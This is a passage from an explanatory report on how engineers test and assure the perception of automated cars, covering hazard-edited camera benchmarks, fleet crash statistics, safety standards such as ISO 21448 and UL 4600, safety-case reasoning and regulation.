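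Jain and colleagues also fed the facts to two learned components. Removing the facts changed one component's choice in more than a third of frames, so it was using them, but neither component scored better with them. Both were weak designs, and a better design might benefit from the facts.

A checker adds more when its perception is more separate from the driving model's. Waymo describes its validation layer as independent, but it also wrote in a 2025 post that the driving model's own object outputs make validation possible on the road. If the layer relies on those outputs, both the planner and the layer could miss an object that the shared encoder misses. NVIDIA's second stack reduces this risk by using its own perception software, although two stacks that use the same cameras can still fail together.

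### Editing the scene

If engineers can't edit the perception output, they can edit the sensor data instead. In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) inserted hazards such as emerging pedestrians and collapsed road surfaces into real camera images. One AI model selected scenes where a hazard was plausible, an image editor added it, and an AI reviewer checked the result. This gave 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes, covering 21 types of hazard. People inspected 168 of the edited scenes and accepted 163.

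Luo and colleagues ran seven research planners on both versions of each scene, with the same route command and driving history. The recorded human path might run through the new hazard, so they could not use it as the correct answer. Instead, they marked a region for the car to avoid and a distance to keep from it. The clearance score is 0% if the trajectory enters the region, 100% if it keeps the full distance, and proportional to the distance kept in between. They also measured how far the hazard moved the trajectory on average.

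| Planner | Trajectories entering the hazard region | Average clearance score | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 1.57 m |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 2.20 m |
| LightEMMA | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.68 m |
| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% | 1.68 m |
| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4% | 1.97 m |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% | 1.40 m |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 1.25 m |

Impromptu VLA reacted most to the edit but wasn't the safest, so a large shift shows only that the planner is sensitive to the edit. When ST-P3 avoided the region, it nearly always kept the full required clearance. OmniDrive avoided the region in 16.6% of scenes, but in those scenes it averaged little more than half the required clearance.

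These figures are alarming, but they aren't crash rates. The hazard region is fixed, so a trajectory counts as unsafe even if the pedestrian would have left by the time the car arrived. Each planner also produced only one plan, while a real car keeps replanning as it approaches. The table doesn't show how many of the original trajectories crossed the same regions, so we can't tell how much better the planners did than if they had ignored the hazard.

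When the network fails, engineers can't tell from the failure alone whether it missed the hazard or detected it and planned badly. They can narrow down the cause by making the hazard larger or better lit and checking whether the trajectory changes. This test is less conclusive than giving a separate planner the ground truth, because the network can misperceive even a clear image.

A further result, from Luo and colleagues, favours explicit descriptions. They asked a vision-language model to choose among five strategies, such as stopping or yielding. It chose acceptably in 51.9% of cases on its own and in 70.7% when another model first wrote a short record of the hazard. The vision-language model only picked from a list, so this doesn't show that such records would improve a trajectory.

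Tesla addresses the problem of the single plan with a simulator, a neural network that generates video for all eight cameras in response to the car's actions. Elluswamy showed it replaying an old failure with a newer driving network, which moved away from a pedestrian earlier. He also showed it making another vehicle cut across the car's path. Engineers also have to validate the simulator, since it may fail to reproduce the glare or half-hidden shape that would have misled the car.

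### Judging the car as a whole

Crash statistics can be collected without knowing how a network works, so they apply equally to every design. Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault, and an end-to-end developer could do the same. With enough miles, such a record can support a claim about how often the car crashes.

A driving record supports a safety claim only for the software that drove the miles. Retraining an end-to-end network to fix one failure can change its behaviour anywhere, and leaves no unchanged planner or detector for which earlier evidence still holds. Waymo's record also can't show that a competitor's system is safe. Waymo's cars have structured outputs and a validation layer, and its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's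 safety bar at the scale it operates.

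## What do safety standards and regulators require of unverified assumptions?

Waymo sets its own safety bar. Several published standards give other companies, and the authorities that approve their cars, a more widely shared basis for judging unverified perception. These standards mostly specify what developers should analyse, document and justify, rather than how accurate perception must be.

Suppose a carmaker combines a planner from one supplier with perception software from another. The planner's supplier has proved that the car stops for pedestrians, assuming that perception detects each one by the time the car is 40 metres away. The car drives at up to 50 km/h, takes one second to respond and brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs up to 38 metres to stop.

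### Forty metres in six standards

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, applies when a fault, such as a broken camera cable or a corrupted memory chip, causes a late detection. Its scope excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. The 2018 edition is still current. A draft of Part 8 for the next edition went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026.

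ISO 26262 offers little help if the camera and computer work as designed but the network overlooks a man in a dark coat. More fundamentally, Hoss and colleagues report that the standard implicitly assumes engineers can specify everything a system should do. For perception, they can specify little beyond the training set.

ISO 21448 covers the man in the dark coat. The 2022 edition is in force, and a working draft of the second edition has been under study since July 2026. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, the standard addresses hazards from "functional insufficiencies". Detecting the man only at 25 metres is a performance insufficiency, and the dark coat at dusk is its triggering condition. The 40-metre detection requirement can also be wrong. On a wet road where the car brakes at only 3 m/s², it needs 46 metres to stop, so it would still hit him even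 if perception met the requirement every time. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019) traces insufficiencies of this sort to invalid assumptions, some of them unwritten.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI components. Its topics include safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, and evidence for an assurance argument. A developer might translate the 40 metres into a maximum rate of late detections and a minimum number of labelled images of people in dark clothing at dusk.

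ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), applies to the whole driving system of cars that drive without constant supervision, including those that never need a human to take over. It suggests numerical limits on risk for the vehicle, from which engineers could derive the 40 metres. ISO published it in April and by December had marked it for revision.

IEEE 2846, from 2022, covers the assumptions a safety model makes about other road users, such as how fast a pedestrian might walk or change direction. Those assumptions help determine how much room a car needs around a pedestrian it has detected, but they don't help if the car fails to detect the pedestrian.

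UL 4600 requires a safety case for the vehicle, so the developer has to state the 40-metre claim and give evidence for it. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes the safety-case approach as a departure from UL's traditional standards. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), was still the latest in June 2026.

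### Who has to show that the assumption holds

Suppliers often develop a component before they know which car it will go into, so they design it for an assumed context. ISO 26262 calls such a component a safety element out of context. Engineers can use it only if they can establish the validity of the assumptions "during integration", a condition that *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) quotes. If an assumption doesn't fit the car, they have to analyse the impact of the difference.

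ISO 21448 has an equivalent arrangement for performance. According to *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), the supplier makes assumptions about how the component will be used and derives from them which insufficiencies matter and how often they may occur. The supplier documents these assumptions together with the known triggering conditions. The carmaker must then establish that the assumptions hold for the whole vehicle.

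In the example, the perception supplier might promise at most one late detection in 100,000 encounters, in daylight, with the camera 1.4 metres above the road. The supplier has to support that promise with tests. The carmaker has to show that its camera is at that height, that its windscreen doesn't dim the image, and that 40 metres is enough to stop in. If the carmaker later raises the top speed to 60 km/h, the car needs 51 metres to stop, so the supplier's promise is no longer sufficient even though the perception software still meets it.

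The danger is that the manufacturer and the supplier may each leave a condition for the other to check. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes using the safety case to check whether the manufacturer has considered everything relevant about where the car will drive, and whether the supplier has considered everything relevant about how its component fits into the car. That requires the companies to share information. At a seminar of safety experts in April 2024, participants noted that companies tend to treat training data as a competitive advantage (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*). This makes it harder for anyone else to evaluate a model.

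### An assumption's place in the safety case

A safety case is structured as a tree, with the main claim at the top and more specific claims below it. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) allows each branch to end in one of four things: evidence, a declared assumption, a reference to a separate case, or a doubt that the developers have examined and accepted. A reviewer can therefore see whether a claim rests on evidence or on an assumption.

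A safety case can assume a claim in one branch that it has to show in another. In *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren (2025) present part of a safety case for an automated car. In the branch that derives limits on driving, they record as an assumption that the car's model of its situation is correct and reliable. Another branch has to show that it is, and there they mark the reliability of perception's outputs and reported uncertainties as open research problems. They cite an argument by Simon Burton and colleagues for reducing the effects of shortcomings in machine learning, but say that this remains challenging.

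### Must every step be a proof?

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls for much stricter reasoning than usual in a safety case. Each reasoning step should be deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the higher one must be true too. Uncertainty then enters only through the evidence at the bottom and any assumptions the developers have declared.

Developers might argue that a car doesn't hit pedestrians because it detects every pedestrian by 40 metres and stops within 38 metres. This argument isn't deductive, because someone could step off the kerb when the car is 15 metres away. Adding the premise that nobody enters the car's path at less than 40 metres makes the argument valid, but also makes it obvious that the premise is false on an ordinary street. The developers then have to lower the speed near pavements or weaken the conclusion.

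Below that, the developers might support the detection claim with separate claims for daylight, dusk, night and rain. That step is deductive only if the list is complete. If they can't yet show that it is, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding an unsupported claim that something is missing, as a reminder.

Evidence can't be deductive, so they propose weighing it. Good evidence must be much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure they discuss is

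[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where e is the evidence and c the claim. The result runs from −1 to 1, and a value near zero means that the evidence hardly bears on the claim. Suppose the claim is that perception detects one pedestrian in a million too late, and the alternative is one in 10,000. A run of 1,000 encounters without a late detection has a probability of 99.9% under the claim and 90.5% under the alternative, so the measure is only about 0.05. After 100,000 clean encounters, it is above 0.999. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgments of "low" or "high" to such numbers.

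Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, uses indefeasibility as the standard for a finished assurance case. He accepts that full knowledge would require omniscience, and settles for well-justified belief. Developers must have searched for doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that would change the decision. They may leave doubts unresolved if they have identified them and judged them tolerable.

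In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, an earlier survey of proposals to formalise safety cases, Graydon doubts that making the arguments deductive achieves much. He gives the example of an argument that engineers looked for hazards adequately and dealt with all the ones they found, so all hazards are under control. Replacing "looked adequately" with "found every hazard" makes the argument deductive, but nobody can know that the new premise is true, so the change "would merely relocate the unavoidable induction". He adds that none of the many methods for measuring confidence in uncertain claims is known to work in all cases. None of the 20 papers he selected gave substantial evidence that formal arguments help.

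Bloomfield and Rushby could agree about the relocation, since they aim to expose doubts. This is useful for perception because a reviewer can challenge a specific claim, such as that the list of lighting conditions is complete. But Graydon's objection still counts against the hope of indefeasible confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, and nobody understands a pedestrian detector that well. Their 2024 paper mainly addresses traditional systems such as flight controls and leaves machine learning to other work.

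According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, argues that they encourage confirmation bias because the people writing them start by presuming that the system is safe. For example, a team that wants to confirm the 40 metres may test with standard dummies in good light. Bloomfield and Rushby propose making the search for objections part of the case, which can include writing a "countercase" that the system is unsafe. Whether this works depends on who writes the countercase and how much time they get.

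### Finding out in service that the assumption has failed

A safety performance indicator is a measurement meant to show when a claim in the safety case stops being true. For the 40 metres, the obvious indicator is the share of pedestrians whom perception misses or detects late, but the car's own detections don't show which pedestrians it missed.

Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) encounter this problem in their example of a pedestrian on a crosswalk. Their paper, *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, describes a process for choosing indicators that a driverless car can measure about itself. They developed the process in a German project with about 40 partner institutions and four prototype vehicles.

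Safety engineers start from the hazard and ask for the probability that the detector will miss a pedestrian. The specialists who built the detector reply that the car can't measure this directly. They offer substitutes, such as the disagreement among several networks, or conditions that affect detection, including the time of day, the weather and the car's speed. They also start from known faults, and might add the processor's temperature, a flag for a detector that has stopped working, or a regular "heartbeat" signal that reveals when a whole computer has failed. A coordinator merges the proposals into a log that gives each indicator's meaning, unit, possible range and, ideally, uncertainty. System engineers then build the interfaces that carry the values.

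Before the project adopted this process, people were often unsure who should specify the indicators, and the specialists often saw the requests as an extra burden. Even afterwards, the team couldn't fully trace each design decision to its reason. Schubert and colleagues also don't give thresholds. A car built this way could report that its networks disagree more than usual, but someone would still have to decide how much disagreement means the 40 metres no longer holds.

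As in the Volkswagen's function monitor, disagreement among networks does not reveal the error if they all fail to detect the man in the dark coat.

A company can learn more by analysing data from its whole fleet afterwards. Its cars could record how far away each pedestrian was when perception first detected them, and analysts could pick out those who had been in plain view at 40 metres. If the supplier's promise of one late detection in 100,000 holds, a fleet with a million encounters a month should record about ten. If late detections are also independent, the chance of 25 or more in a month is about one in 20,000, so a count of 25 would be strong evidence, perhaps before anyone was hurt, that the promise had failed. The count leaves out pedestrians whom perception never detected. The company can find those only by re-examining recordings with other software or human labellers, or by waiting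 for a crash report.

The safety argument by Gyllenhammar and colleagues includes a goal that the developer keeps collecting data from the road to update its models and confirm or reject them. Without that data, the safety case would describe only what the developer believed at release.

### What the law asks for

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the manufacturer to declare a forward detection range of at least 46 metres for a system that drives at up to 60 km/h, and longer ranges for higher speeds. A testing body checks the declared range using targets that include a stationary pedestrian. The regulation was written for motorway-type roads, where pedestrians are not allowed.

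Testing a distance this way shows that perception can detect a pedestrian at 46 metres, but the planner's proof holds only if it does so practically every time. Ten successes in ten trials would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%.

The broader UN regulation of June 2026 takes a safety-case approach, so the manufacturer must justify the detection range its car needs. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, requires the system to detect and respond to relevant objects and events. Its indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, about half the rate for German drivers in 2019, applies to the vehicle as a whole.

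In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in 2022 that a manufacturer could gain approval either by obtaining international type approval or by showing that its car was at least equivalently safe (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*). Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act also makes an "authorised self-driving entity" responsible for how the car drives. A carmaker in that role couldn't pass this responsibility to the supplier of its perception software.

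US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, most of which concern equipment and crash protection. The 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking comes closer to testing perception, since its tests use pedestrian dummies in daylight and darkness. A car passes if it avoids touching the dummy, regardless of how far away it was when it detected the dummy. NHTSA also collects crash reports from companies that run automated cars and oversees recalls, including Waymo's recall over the utility pole. It can therefore act on a perception defect after the defect has become apparent.

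Requirements on outcomes work for cars of any design, but total figures can hide a systematic error. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. A perception system that failed to recognise these children could cause this, and the cars would still meet a target based on total deaths. Koopman and Widen therefore want regulators to consider who bears the risk and whether a particular feature is unreasonably dangerous, as well as the overall death rate.

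To write perception requirements into law, regulators would need an agreed way to infer a car's safety from its detector's performance. ISCaP is one attempt at this, but participants in the 2024 seminar saw no consensus. They called "safety metric for ML" a contradiction, because safety is a property of the whole system, and recommended attaching metrics to specific requirements instead of to components. They counted finding metrics for machine-learning components that are "suitable for legal inclusion" among the field's most pressing unsolved problems.
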